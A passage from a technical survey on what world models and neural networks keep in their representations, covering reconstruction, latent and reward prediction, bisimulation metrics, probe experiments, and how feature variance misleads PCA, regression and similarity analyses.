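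The theorem also concerns information that someone could extract by querying the agent's policy enough times. It doesn't guarantee that a probe could find a map inside the network, or that the network spaces states as the reference description does. The curve for the road, for example, kept the exact position but not the spacing.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extended the result to agents that observe only part of their environment and showed that it also holds for less general agents. The original proof required success on all goals up to a given depth, which measures how far ahead the agent has to reason. The new proof requires success only on the goals at that depth that combine two subgoals. The theorem therefore applies to more agents, but they must still be competent at many kinds of long-range goals, whereas the MuZero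 agents that He and colleagues tested had just one goal each.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise holds that a world model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its intended purpose. A generalist agent's purpose, however, covers many tasks, some of which its designers may not foresee. If one of those tasks depends on the lamp, a model trained only on reaching the charger may be of no use.

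## Prediction, reconstruction and reward in world models for control

Training a world model on more than value might make it keep facts such as the state of the lamp. World models for control learn from three main signals, alone or together. Reconstruction trains a decoder to rebuild the camera image from the model's internal state. Latent prediction trains the model to predict its own next internal state, or latent, without comparing anything with the image. Reward prediction trains the model to predict the points the agent will earn. DreamerV3, a widely used agent that trains its policy on futures imagined by its world model, combines all three. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, relies on latent prediction.

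### What lowers each loss

Suppose the robot's camera also shows a signal light that is red or green. If the internal state omits the light's colour or the pattern on the carpet, the decoder gets some pixels wrong and the reconstruction error rises. The size of the error depends on how many pixels an object covers and how much they vary, whether or not the robot needs the object.

With latent prediction, the error depends on how predictable the light is. Suppose one number in the internal state is $+a$ for green and $-a$ for red, and the light keeps its colour from one step to the next with probability $p$. The best guess at the next value is $(2p-1)$ times the current one, and its average squared error is

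$$E = 4p(1-p)\,a^2.$$

This error is $a^2$ if the light changes at random ($p=0.5$), $0.36a^2$ if $p=0.9$, and zero if the light never changes. The lamp, which switches at every step ($p=0$), also adds no error. A model that doesn't store the light avoids the error for any value of $p$.

By the same reasoning, a model could avoid all error by giving every image the same internal state. Researchers prevent this collapse by adding a loss term that keeps the state varied, by computing the target with a slowly updated copy of the encoder, or both. The state then has to contain some information about the image, and predictable information adds the least error. When a separate copy computes the target, training doesn't directly remove information about a random light from the state, but storing it doesn't improve any prediction either.

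The light matters for reward prediction only if it affects the reward. If going left earns a point when the light is green and going right earns one when it is red, a model can't predict the reward without the colour.

### Distances defined by reward

Bisimulation defines which differences between states matter for reward. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to the same groups of bisimilar states. The definition is recursive, so it also captures differences that affect reward only later. Bisimulation constrains which states a representation may merge, whereas value equivalence constrains a model's predictions.

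A bisimulation metric replaces this yes-or-no condition with a distance. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, start from

$$d(s_i,s_j)=\max_a\Big[(1-c)\,\big|R(s_i,a)-R(s_j,a)\big| + c\,W_1\big(P(\cdot\mid s_i,a),P(\cdot\mid s_j,a);d\big)\Big].$$

The first term compares the two states' immediate rewards $R$ for action $a$, and the second compares the probabilities $P$ of their next states. Turning one distribution into the other requires moving probability between states. The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the smallest possible total of probability moved times the distance it moves, as measured by $d$ itself. The constant $c$, which is below 1, sets the weight given to the future.

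In the robot's world, two states that differ only in the lamp are at distance 0, so the metric ignores the lamp. Its distances between the three places also don't match the floor plan. With $c=0.9$, these distances are as follows:

| Places | Bisimulation distance |
|---|---|
| Next to the charger and at the charger | 0.10 |
| Far from the charger and at the charger | 0.09 |
| Far from the charger and next to it | 0.19 |

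The robot passes the middle place on its way from the far place to the charger, but the metric puts the charger between the other two. A robot at the far place and one at the charger both earn no reward from their next move, so the metric treats these two places as more alike than either is to the middle place. An encoder that matched this metric perfectly would be ideal for predicting reward but would badly distort the layout of the floor.

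Zhang, McAllister and colleagues trained encoders to match such distances, in a method called deep bisimulation for control. For two internal states $z_i$ and $z_j$, training brings $\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert_1$ close to the difference in reward plus a discounted distance between the predicted next states. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) points out that computing this target requires the distances that the network is learning.

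Rare rewards make the problem worse. Before the robot first reaches the charger, every recorded reward is 0, so setting all distances to 0 satisfies the formula exactly. The encoder could then merge every state. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) traces some failures of these methods to an unstable dependence on reward when rewards are sparse.

### A visible signal that latent prediction loses

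Latent prediction and bisimulation differ in how they treat a signal that changes at random and determines which action earns a reward. Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, tested this case with 12-by-12-pixel images. Each had a moving striped background and a 3-by-3 patch in one corner that could take two values. In some versions the agent's action changed the patch, and in others the patch changed independently. Pendharkar also varied whether the patch determined which action earned a point or had no effect on reward.

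All the networks used the same encoder and were trained on 20,000 transitions, each a record of one step. Pendharkar then trained a linear probe to read the patch from the frozen internal state. The table gives the probe's average accuracy over three training runs. "Chance" means an accuracy of 0.51 or 0.52, since guessing would give 0.50.

| Training signal | Controlled, affects reward | Controlled, irrelevant | Not controlled, irrelevant | Not controlled, affects reward |
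|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Latent prediction | Chance | Chance | Chance | Chance |
| Latent prediction, given the action | Chance | Chance | Chance | Chance |
| Latent prediction plus a guess at the action | 0.67 | 0.67 | Chance | Chance |
| Latent prediction plus reward prediction | 1.00 | Chance | Chance | 1.00 |

In the last column, the critical case, the patch was in plain view and determined the right action, but latent prediction lost it, with an accuracy of 0.51. Adding reward prediction raised the accuracy to 1.00. The agent acted at random in these data, so a model could predict the reward exactly if it kept the patch and could only guess otherwise. Reconstruction also kept the patch, along with the irrelevant ones. In a second environment, a small grid world, the accuracies without and with reward prediction were again 0.51 and 1.00.

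This is purpose-driven distortion, because the encoder, the images and the capacity stayed fixed. Enlarging the internal state from 16 to 1,024 numbers raised the accuracy of latent prediction only from 0.51 to 0.56. With reward prediction, accuracy was 1.00 up to 512 numbers and fell to 0.91 at 1,024. Pendharkar attributes the drop to too little training for that size.

Perhaps latent prediction had collapsed and lost everything. Pendharkar checked this with effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions the internal states really use. If $p_i$ is the share of the total singular values that belongs to direction $i$, then

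$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

The effective rank is 4 for four equal shares, but only about 1.2 for shares of 97, 1, 1 and 1 per cent. The networks that had lost the patch had an effective rank of 38 to 42, so their states were still varied. In the grid world the rank was only about 3, below the 5 that Pendharkar required to rule out collapse. But training with reconstruction preserved the patch there with a rank of 3.3, which suggests that the rank was low because the images were simple.

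A small amount of reward information helped. The probe's accuracy was 0.72 when 1 per cent of transitions had a reward label, 0.77 at 2 per cent (400 labelled steps) and 1.00 at 5 per cent (1,000 labelled steps). The 2 per cent result is just above 0.75, Pendharkar's threshold for counting the feature as kept.

To separate predictability from relevance, Pendharkar varied how often the patch kept its value but always had it determine the right action. In a third environment, with 32-by-32-pixel images, latent prediction gave an average accuracy of 0.61 when the patch was random and 1.00 when it was constant. The 1.00 is hard to interpret because a constant patch may have only one value in the test data, and a probe that always gave that value would then be right every time. Results for a patch that changes only occasionally would be more convincing.

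Unpredictability can't explain another result in the table. When the agent controls the patch and the model receives the action, the next value is predictable, so storing the patch adds no prediction error, yet the network still lost it. Pendharkar describes the controlled, relevant patch as a trivial case that every objective keeps, but plain latent prediction lost that one too. A likely reason is that the moving background already provided enough predictable variation to keep the state varied, so the network could meet its objective without the patch. Latent prediction may therefore lose a feature simply because the objective doesn't require it, which is always true of unpredictable features.

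Training a model to predict the action from two successive states is a common way to make it keep information about what the agent controls. The evidence for this method here is weak, since its average of 0.67 comes from one run that scored 1.00 and two near chance. The method missed the critical patch when actions were random. It kept the patch perfectly when the agent usually chose the right action, because the action then revealed the patch's value. Data from a competent agent could therefore prevent some of these losses, even without reward labels.

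### When the background fills the model

Reconstruction has the opposite fault. In a 64-by-64 image, a ball of 16 pixels covers 0.4 per cent of the area. If its pixels vary as much as the rest, a model can omit the ball and offset the error by capturing an extra 0.4 per cent of the background's variation. Rate-distortion theory predicts this allocation when every pixel counts equally, and a moving video in the background adds plenty of variation to capture.

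Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026), in *STARWM*, tested what DreamerV3 keeps in such scenes. They placed a geometric figure on random video backgrounds and gave no reward. The agent's actions changed the figure's shape, size and colour, but its position was random at every step. DreamerV3 recorded the position almost exactly, although it was useless for prediction. Its record of the figure's shape, which was predictable, became less accurate as the model predicted 15 steps ahead. A probe applied only to the encoded image would have missed much of this loss.

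Their own model, StarWM, uses attention to choose which parts of the image enter the internal state and reconstructs the rest separately. It discarded most of the information about the shape's position when the position was random, but kept it when the shape followed a predictable path. By default, the attention learns from two signals, predicting the agent's action and recognizing content that stays consistent over time. Neither is reliable for objects that matter but that the agent doesn't directly control. The next table gives the agent's scores on two tasks with such objects and video backgrounds, with and without reward prediction to guide the attention.

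| Task | Order of video frames | Default | With reward guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a fixed target | Random | 690 | 657 |
| Reach a fixed target | Original | 391 | 789 |
| Catch a ball in a cup | Random | 98 | 303 |
| Catch a ball in a cup | Original | 114 | 304 |

When the video's frames were in random order, the fixed target was more consistent than the video, and the default attention focused on it. When the frames were in their original order, the video was consistent too, and the agent's score fell. In a related test with probes, the same change in the background reduced the $R^2$ for the position of a fixed object from 0.80 to 0.13. The objective was the same in both cases, so the data determined how much information the model lost. The scores resemble Pendharkar's result in a richer simulation, but a score alone can't show that the model left the ball out of its representation.

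Capacity matters more for this fault than for the lost patch. Fu, Yang and colleagues (*Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, 2021) trained three sizes of Dreamer, an earlier version of DreamerV3, to make a simulated cheetah run. Even the smallest did well against a plain background. All three did much worse against a video, but the larger models did better than the smallest because they could represent both the video and the cheetah. In contrast, a larger state barely helped latent prediction keep Pendharkar's patch.

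Removing the decoder avoids using capacity on pixels, but it can hurt performance. Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) reports that earlier versions of Dreamer without reconstruction consistently did worse on difficult benchmarks, and that its Dreamer-CDP closes the gap. Relying on reward alone can leave out information needed for control. According to a summary of Fu and colleagues' work, the centre of mass of a simulated humanoid is enough to predict its reward but not to control its limbs. *TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) adds that standard benchmarks often hide the weakness of reconstruction because their backgrounds are static and the important objects fill much of the image.

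Bisimulation should handle backgrounds well, since a background that doesn't affect reward adds no distance between states. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots with videos playing behind them and on a simulated highway with changing weather and light. It handled these distractions better than methods that learn by reconstructing the image or by predicting the future.

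Explicit distances may contribute little to these results. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) compared five such methods with simpler ones across 370 combinations of task and noise, and measured how well each encoder filtered out the noise. When they isolated the effect of matching distances explicitly, the benefit was marginal. One strong competitor predicted only the reward and the next internal state, and another learned from reward alone. They also found that greyscale video backgrounds, a common test, added little difficulty, while random pixel noise remained hard. Success against a video background is therefore limited evidence that an encoder keeps only what matters for the task.

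### How many directions a reward can add

Pendharkar's agent needed one yes-or-no fact, and one reward was enough to restore it. Larger environments contain many relevant facts, and a single reward may not make a model keep them all. Vakalis studied this by separating three properties of a variable. A variable is reachable if some training signal contains enough information to identify it. It is admitted if a probe can recover it from the trained state with at least a preset accuracy. Its assignment is the signal the model relies on for it when more than one could supply it.

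The signal may be visible in every image (an object's colour), appear only once (an instruction), or be invisible but detectable from how things move (friction). The hidden coefficient from the first section could be inferred from its effect in the input sequence, but next-token prediction did not lead the model to represent it.

Vakalis then asked how much a reward or value target can add to what the model already keeps. The answer depends on supervision rank, the number of independent quantities that the targets require the model to predict. If $L$ is the list of variables a task needs and the targets are weighted sums of them, $Y=U^\top L$, then

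$$r_{\text{sup}}=\operatorname{rank}\big(\operatorname{Cov}(Y)\big)=\operatorname{rank}\big(U^\top\Sigma_L U\big),$$

where $\Sigma_L$ is the covariance of $L$. Suppose the robot's task needs two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, which vary independently. Predicting both $x+y$ and $3(x+y)$ has a supervision rank of 1, because the second answer follows from the first. Predicting $x+y$ and $x-y$ has a rank of 2 and determines both coordinates.

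To test this, Vakalis generated 64-by-64 images from four slowly changing hidden variables and added a much more prominent distractor. A linear probe could read the four variables from the images themselves with an $R^2$ of about 0.85. A model in the style of DreamerV3 then learned to reconstruct the images and to predict a single value, a weighted sum of the variables. Probing the trained model for all four variables gave an $R^2$ of only 0.10. Replacing the single value with all four variables as prediction targets raised the $R^2$ to 0.765.

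The low score is about what we would expect if the model had weakly learned only one direction. If the four variables are independent and have equal variance, capturing one direction perfectly gives an $R^2$ of 0.25. The model recovered its own target with an $R^2$ of 0.487, so that direction would contribute about a quarter of that, or 0.12.

The single target and the full target also differed in their encoding and in the part of the network that predicted them, so this comparison alone can't show that rank was the cause. Vakalis varied the number of independent targets from one to four within the same design, and the model gained one direction for each target. When the targets were values, the $R^2$ for the whole state rose from 0.110 with one target to 0.272 with two, 0.469 with three and 0.545 with four. Giving a single target more weight did not add a second direction, and shuffling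 the targets between examples removed the effect.

These probes read only the part of the model's state inferred from the current image, but the model also has a recurrent memory. In an earlier version of the experiment, the network that predicted the targets could also read the memory, and it used the memory while the distractor continued to fill the image part. Someone who probed only the image part would have wrongly concluded that the model had omitted the variables, because they were stored in the memory.

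Supervision rank matters only for variables that the other signals leave out. In another environment, where all four variables were visible in each observation, reconstruction alone was enough to keep them. Adding one value target gave at least 90 per cent of the reward achieved with the full set.

A single reward can also constrain several directions if it depends on them nonlinearly, and Vakalis limits the exact count to linear targets. This nonlinear dependence may explain why the small MuZero agents in MountainCar kept both position and velocity. The value there depends on whether the car has enough speed at its current position, and a single weighted sum of position and velocity may not capture this. Training those agents to also reconstruct observations gave them more independent targets, and it helped most where rewards were rare.

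### Why the loss does not reveal the content

Training loss may not reliably show what a model contains. One way to use it is to remove each source of information in turn and infer that the model relied on the one whose removal raises the loss most. Vakalis tested a version of this method with a parameter that a model could learn either directly from each image or from how the environment responded to actions over time.

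Each route worked when it was the only one available. Vakalis then chose two settings, one where the direct route would reduce the training loss more and one where the temporal route would. Before training the models, Vakalis predicted that they would rely on the route that reduced the loss more in each setting. Instead, every model relied on the direct route in both. When Vakalis removed reconstruction in the second setting, a probe recovered the parameter from the temporal route with an $R^2$ of 0.90, so the model was able to learn it that way.

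A model won't necessarily learn the solution that offers the largest gain. It may learn an easier one early, which leaves less for the other to add. Vakalis lists explanations of this kind but doesn't choose between them.

Chance also affects whether a model learns the parameter. Vakalis trained 20 models with the same design, data and number of steps, near the point where a model begins to learn the temporal route. Nine learned the parameter well enough to pass the threshold and 11 did not. The nine tended to have a lower loss on new data, but the loss could not have been used to predict which models would succeed.

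The total loss may reveal little about whether a model's internal states encode the hidden coefficient. Models trained only to predict the next token had losses between 1.81 and 1.84, and no probe could recover the coefficient from them. Models with an extra output for the coefficient had similar losses on the same prediction task, between 1.80 and 1.87, but a probe recovered the coefficient from one of them with an $R^2$ of 0.78.

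*Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) proposes measuring how much of a model's reward prediction depends on directions in its state that future observations could reveal. This score comes closer than the loss to measuring what the model's state represents, but the paper notes that rescaling one coordinate of the state can change the score without changing anything the model computes.

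### Wear and dirt in a simulated jet engine

*Reward, or the Observation Stream?* compares reward with latent prediction in a case where both leave out something important. Its simulator, TurboSens, produces sensor readings from an ageing jet engine. The hidden state consists of wear, which builds up slowly, and a layer of dust and deposits, called fouling, which masks the wear. The agent chooses when to carry out maintenance, which periodically clears the fouling. Since the simulator records wear and fouling, the researchers could compare both with what each network had learned.

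One network learned from reward through PPO, a standard method that adjusts a policy directly. Its internal state tracked the fouling, which the policy has to respond to, and discarded the wear. A network trained by latent prediction on the sensor readings recovered the wear better and was insensitive to fouling. This fits the formula for the signal light, since slow wear is easy to predict from one flight to the next, while maintenance can clear the fouling suddenly. A mechanic could therefore learn little about the engine's wear from the reward-trained agent's internal state, even if the agent scheduled maintenance well.

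The researchers then trained an encoder by latent prediction, froze it, and trained a policy on top with PPO. The policy earned as much on the default reward as one trained with PPO throughout, and the encoder recovered wear better. This is somewhat puzzling, because a policy that must react to fouling seems to need a state that contains it. The frozen encoder may have kept enough information about fouling for the policy to use, or the default reward may depend on fouling less than the first comparison suggests. Testing several rewards that depend on fouling to different degrees would help decide between these explanations.

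In a simpler version of the simulator, the true wear state consists of ten numbers. According to that version's dataset card on Hugging Face, a linear probe could miss wear information that an encoder stores nonlinearly. If the comparison used a linear probe, the reward-trained network may have kept more information about wear than it appeared to.

Agents trained on the same reward can also learn different representations, depending on the learning algorithm. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) compares PPO with DQN, a method that learns the value of each action. In a corridor with a goal in the middle, positions three steps to the left and three steps to the right are mirror images with the same value, but they call for opposite moves. Two positions on the left have different values but call for the same move.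 In a navigation task, DQN tended to represent mirror-image situations with the same value alike, while PPO tended to represent situations that call for the same move alike, even when both performed about equally well. The finding that PPO discards wear may therefore not hold for every agent trained on reward.

### From coin flips to real video

Most of the recent evidence comes from preprints and small synthetic environments, often with three training runs per condition. The video backgrounds and the driving simulator are more complex, but researchers mainly measured performance in them, which is less direct evidence about which variables the models kept. Halvagal and colleagues report that large language models show differences similar to those between DQN and PPO, depending on the prompt. Pendharkar tested no large pretrained models and leaves open whether systems such as V-JEPA 2-AC,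 a large video model for robots, lose relevant signals in the same way.

Real signals are rarely as unpredictable as Pendharkar's patch. A traffic light almost always has the same colour in two successive frames of video. If it keeps its colour with a probability of 0.99 per frame, storing it adds an error of only $0.04a^2$ when the model predicts one frame ahead. But uncertainty grows with the distance. At $k$ frames ahead, the error is

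$$E_k=\big(1-(2p-1)^{2k}\big)\,a^2,$$

which reaches $0.87a^2$ at 50 frames. The same light is then almost as unpredictable as a coin flip. A large video model might therefore keep the light if it learns to predict the next frame and lose it if it learns to predict two seconds ahead. An experimenter could test this by training the same network on the same driving videos with different prediction distances, and probing each version for the colour of the light.

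## Easy and hard features with equal use but unequal strength

Simple features can dominate a network's activity even when the objective treats them the same as complex ones, so it is risky to infer an objective from a representation. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) studied this problem in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* by giving two features the same role in one network and making one harder to compute.

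Their network receives a list of zeros and ones, has four hidden layers, and answers two yes-or-no questions:

$$f_{\text{easy}} = A, \qquad f_{\text{hard}} = (W+X+Y+Z) \bmod 2.$$

The easy answer repeats one digit, $A$. The hard answer is 1 if an odd number of the four digits $W$, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ are 1. If the digits are random, knowing three of the four doesn't help predict the answer. The rest of the list is noise. After training, the network gave both answers perfectly for new inputs.

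Lampinen and colleagues measured each feature's strength in the last hidden layer, which feeds both outputs directly. They fitted a linear regression that predicts the layer's activity from the feature's value, and calculated the share of the variance it explains:

$$R_f^2 = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W_f f(I)-\phi(I)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi(I)\rVert^2}.$$

Here $\phi(I)$ is the activity for input $I$ after subtracting the average, and $W_f$ contains the fitted weights. A probe works in the opposite direction, from the activity to the feature, so it can predict a feature perfectly even if that feature explains very little of the activity.

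Lampinen and colleagues report in a 2025 article that the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance in the network's activity and the hard one only about 5 per cent. With shares of exactly 50 and 5 per cent, changing the easy feature would move the activity about 3.2 times as far as changing the hard one. If the reference description gives the two answers equal weight, this imbalance is rescaling. It grew during training. The network mastered the easy feature almost at once, but the variance due to that feature kept rising while the network learned the hard one.

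### Unequal variance, equal use

A layer with four numbers is enough to show how this can happen. Let $e$ and $h$ be the easy and hard features, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The layer also contains two unrelated noise values.

| Number in the layer | Possible values | Share of variance | Weight in the easy output | Weight in the hard output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3e$ | −3 or 3 | 50% | 1/3 | 0 |
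| $h$ | −1 or 1 | 5.6% | 0 | 1 |
| Noise | −2 or 2 | 22.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Noise | −2 or 2 | 22.2% | 0 | 0 |

The outputs are exactly $e$ and $h$, so the network uses both features equally well. But the easy feature has nine times the variance of the hard one, and each noise value has four times the variance of the hard feature even though it affects neither output.

The shares could also change without any change in the answers. If the network tripled $h$ and divided its output weight by 3, both features would have the same variance. More generally, a two-layer linear network with weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ satisfies

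$$W_2W_1x=(W_2G^{-1})(GW_1)x$$

for any invertible matrix $G$, so it can rearrange its hidden layer freely if the next layer compensates. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show analytically that such networks can have similar representations but different functions, and the reverse.

Stronger features are more robust to noise. If random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 were added to each number in the table, the hard answer would be wrong 2.3 per cent of the time and the easy one about once in a billion. Braun and colleagues find that networks robust to noise in their weights have less freedom and must use task-specific representations. Strength may therefore be better evidence of purpose in networks that had to tolerate noise during training.

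### Why the easy feature dominates

One cause of the gap in strength is that the network learns the easy feature first. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues trained a network until it had mastered the hard feature, then added the easy one. This narrowed the gap somewhat, but the easy feature was still stronger. Training on the easy feature first made little difference, as expected.

Another cause is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, which produce different patterns of activity. The simplest example is XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two digits, $X$ and $Y$, is 1. One network could store whether at least one digit is 1 (OR) and whether both are (AND), then subtract the second value from the first. Another could store whether only $X$ is 1 and whether only $Y$ is, then add the two values.

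| $X, Y$ | XOR | OR, AND | Only $X$, only $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The OR–AND network represents the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) identically, while the other network does the same for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so no decoder can turn either representation into the other. In both networks, XOR explains only a third of the layer's variance, even though everything in the layer contributes to computing it.

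Lampinen and colleagues allowed for this by predicting the activity from all 16 possible patterns of $W$, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, which captures any way of encoding the hard feature from those digits. A large gap remained in networks that had learned both features together. The gap disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first, and in some cases the hard feature explained slightly more variance than the easy one. They conclude that learning order and the variety of possible encodings together explain the gap. However, the comparison favors the hard feature, because it counts any activity that reflects the four digits, including activity that doesn't help to compute the answer. Even in an untrained network, the 16 patterns explained more variance than the easy feature did.

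How common a feature is in the data also affects how much variance it explains. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on two easy and two hard features. One feature of each kind was present in 50 per cent of the examples and the other in 10 per cent. The networks identified all four features perfectly, but the rare ones explained less of the variance in the networks' activity. Part of this difference may be arithmetic, because a rare feature changes less often from one example to the next. If it moved the activity as far as a common one, it would explain only 36 per cent as much variance.

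In transformers, the position of an answer in the output sequence had a similar effect. The researchers trained 128 networks to read strings of letters and give eight answers, and randomized the order of the answers for each network. Earlier answers had stronger representations in the final layer before the output, although the order was unrelated to their importance.

In networks that answered questions about English sentences, the identity of a noun explained more variance near the output than whether the noun was singular or plural. The training objective may contribute to this imbalance, because naming a noun requires the network to distinguish more possible answers than classifying it as singular or plural does.

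Strength isn't a reliable guide to difficulty either. Convolutional networks that classified the colour, texture and shape of an object represented colour, the easiest feature, most strongly. ResNets, which let information skip layers, represented shape most strongly, even though they also learned colour first. With only two answer categories and two irrelevant objects added to each image, the ResNets instead represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. In the original network, combining the Adam training algorithm with dropout (switching off random units during training) could reverse the gap in strength between the easy and hard features by the end of training.

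### What the imbalance does to common methods

Principal component analysis, which revealed the threads and fragments in Park's city networks, ranks directions by variance. In the four-number layer, it would rank the easy feature first, the two noise values next and the hard feature last. A researcher who kept the first three components would retain 94 per cent of the variance but lose the hard answer completely. In one of Lampinen and colleagues' networks, the first two components preserved the easy answer perfectly, but accuracy on the hard answer stayed at chance until they kept at least four. Each easy feature they added to the training task moved the hard feature about one component further down the ranking.

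Sparse autoencoders can have the same problem. These small networks rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Their training minimizes the squared error of this reconstruction, and capturing a weak feature reduces that error less than capturing a strong one.

Regression can mislead researchers who compare a model with a brain by using the model to predict recorded brain activity. If the recorded activity looked like the four-number layer, a model that tracked only the easy feature would explain 50 per cent of the variance, and one that tracked only the hard feature would explain 5.6 per cent. Researchers often judge such scores against a limit, which is how well one person's brain activity predicts another's. Lampinen and colleagues warn that this limit can also mislead, because two people may compute the same hard feature in incompatible ways.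 A model could then reach the limit without computing that feature.

Some newer methods also use variance as a measure of importance. *ICON decomposition* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts that image networks rely on, treats a concept's share of the variance in a layer as its true importance. It first gives every unit equal variance. This would remove the imbalance in the four-number layer, where each feature has its own unit, but probably not in the trained network, where most units respond mainly to the easy feature.

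### Networks that share a task but look different

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is a method from neuroscience for comparing two systems. The researcher gives both the same inputs, measures the distance between each system's responses to every pair of inputs, and calculates the correlation between the two lists of distances. Like CKA, it doesn't require matching individual units, but large distances still influence the result most.

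Suppose we compare the four-number network with one network that represents only $e$ and another that represents only $h$. With squared distances and a large random sample of inputs, the correlation is 0.84 for the easy-only network and 0.09 for the hard-only network. The four-number network looks almost unrelated to the hard-only network, even though it computes both features perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks.

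They also found that networks trained on the same hard features could look less alike than networks trained on different tasks. Networks with several hard features were less similar to one another than to networks that learned easy features from the same digits. The two XOR networks show how this can happen. Both compute XOR perfectly, but their squared distances across the six pairs of inputs have a correlation of −1, the lowest possible value. A network that only copies $X$ and $Y$ has a correlation of 0 with each XOR network, so RSA would rate both as more similar to the copying network than to each other.

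The problem persisted with cosine distance, which compares the directions of two activity patterns and ignores their lengths. Ignoring variance altogether, by giving every direction equal weight, would create a different problem. A network whose two outputs are weighted sums of its last hidden layer can use at most two directions in that layer, so the unused directions would dominate the comparison.

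### Computing with encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption is a more extreme example of a mismatch between what a system computes and what an observer can read. It allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. In a simplified version of one scheme, the secret key is an odd number, say 101. To encrypt a digit $m$, which is 0 or 1, we choose a random whole number $q$ and a small random whole number $r$, and compute

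$$c = 101q+2r+m.$$

To decrypt $c$, we divide it by 101 and check the remainder. An even remainder means 0 and an odd one means 1. For example, 714 and 409 both encode 1, since their remainders are 7 and 5. Their sum, 1,123, has a remainder of 12, so it encodes 0, which is $(1+1) \bmod 2$. Adding four encrypted digits computes the hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' experiment. Multiplication works too, and with both operations a computer can in principle carry out any calculation on the digits, provided it keeps the remainders below 101.

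This proves that a system can use information systematically without storing it in a form that a simple probe can read, so a probe's failure doesn't establish omission. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, describe the difference with V-information, which measures how much a restricted class of decoders can extract:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(x\to z)=H_{\mathcal V}(z)-H_{\mathcal V}(z\mid x).$$

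The first term on the right is the uncertainty about a feature $z$ without access to $x$, and the second is the uncertainty that remains when the best decoder in the class $\mathcal V$ uses $x$. Encrypting an image preserves all its information in Shannon's sense, but may leave almost none that a linear probe can extract.

The example doesn't show that ordinary training produces such codes. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar practical constraints may favour simpler formats in brains and trained networks. If a network's outputs are weighted sums of its last hidden layer, its answers must also be linearly readable in that layer, however earlier layers encode them. Both features in the experiment were readable there, so a researcher who knew to look for the hard one could have found it.

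### What decoding and intervention can still establish

Lampinen and colleagues accept a practical test for whether a pattern of activity represents a feature. A researcher must be able to decode the feature reliably, and changing the pattern must change the system's behaviour as expected. Both the easy and the hard feature pass this test. In the 2024 experiments, the researchers calculated the average difference in activity between inputs with and without a feature, then added or subtracted multiples of it. They could flip the network's answer about either feature for every test input. This affected the answer about the other feature only when the change was extremely large.

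The hard answers flipped with smaller changes, as we would expect from the four-number layer. Changing the easy answer from 1 to −1 requires moving $3e$ by more than 3, while changing the hard answer requires moving $h$ by more than 1. If a researcher pushed both numbers by the same amount, the hard feature would look more important, whereas ranking by variance puts the easy feature first. It is fairer to measure each push as a fraction of the distance between the feature's two values, and by that measure both answers flip just past one half.

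Weak features make it hard to find everything a network uses, though researchers can still show that it represents and uses a particular feature. Researchers often use PCA, regression or clustering to choose where to intervene, and may never test a feature that these tools miss. A strong intervention on one feature can also overwhelm the contribution of another, making the first look like the only cause. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible, because behaviour that the known features can't explain shows that something is missing. In their small network, removing the easy feature would leave the hard answers intact, so the researcher would know to look for another feature.

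A feature's strength is therefore not evidence of its importance to the objective. The feature may be strong because the network learned it early or saw it often. Comparing objectives only partly solves this problem. In networks trained on four features, including more hard ones tended to increase the variance due to the simpler ones. An easy feature's strength can thus change with the objective even though the network needs the feature no more than before, and this change could be mistaken for purpose-driven distortion. The stretching that Brandon and colleagues found is better evidence of purpose, because it moved with the boundary between answers that were equally easy to learn.

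A feature's strength can also affect what a network learns next. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the network's activity, using a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly reliable predictors, the classifiers relied more on the easy one. The inductive bias probe also relies on training for new tasks, so it could be sensitive to the same imbalance.

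### Weak but important features in larger models

Fel and colleagues extracted 10,000 features from a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. Simple features, such as the colours of grass and sky, dominated early in training, and complex ones emerged gradually. Complex features tended to matter less to the network's decisions. This suggests that easier features are often more important in realistic networks, where many features help to predict the same label. But the researchers found the features by training a dictionary to reconstruct the network's activity, so they may have missed weak features that mattered.

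*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to study a language model on a task where it had to complete a sentence with the right name. All the autoencoder's features explained 99.7 per cent of the variance at the end of the sentence, but the fifteen that responded selectively to names explained only 30.7 per cent. Most of the activity therefore reflected something else, even where the model had to choose a name.

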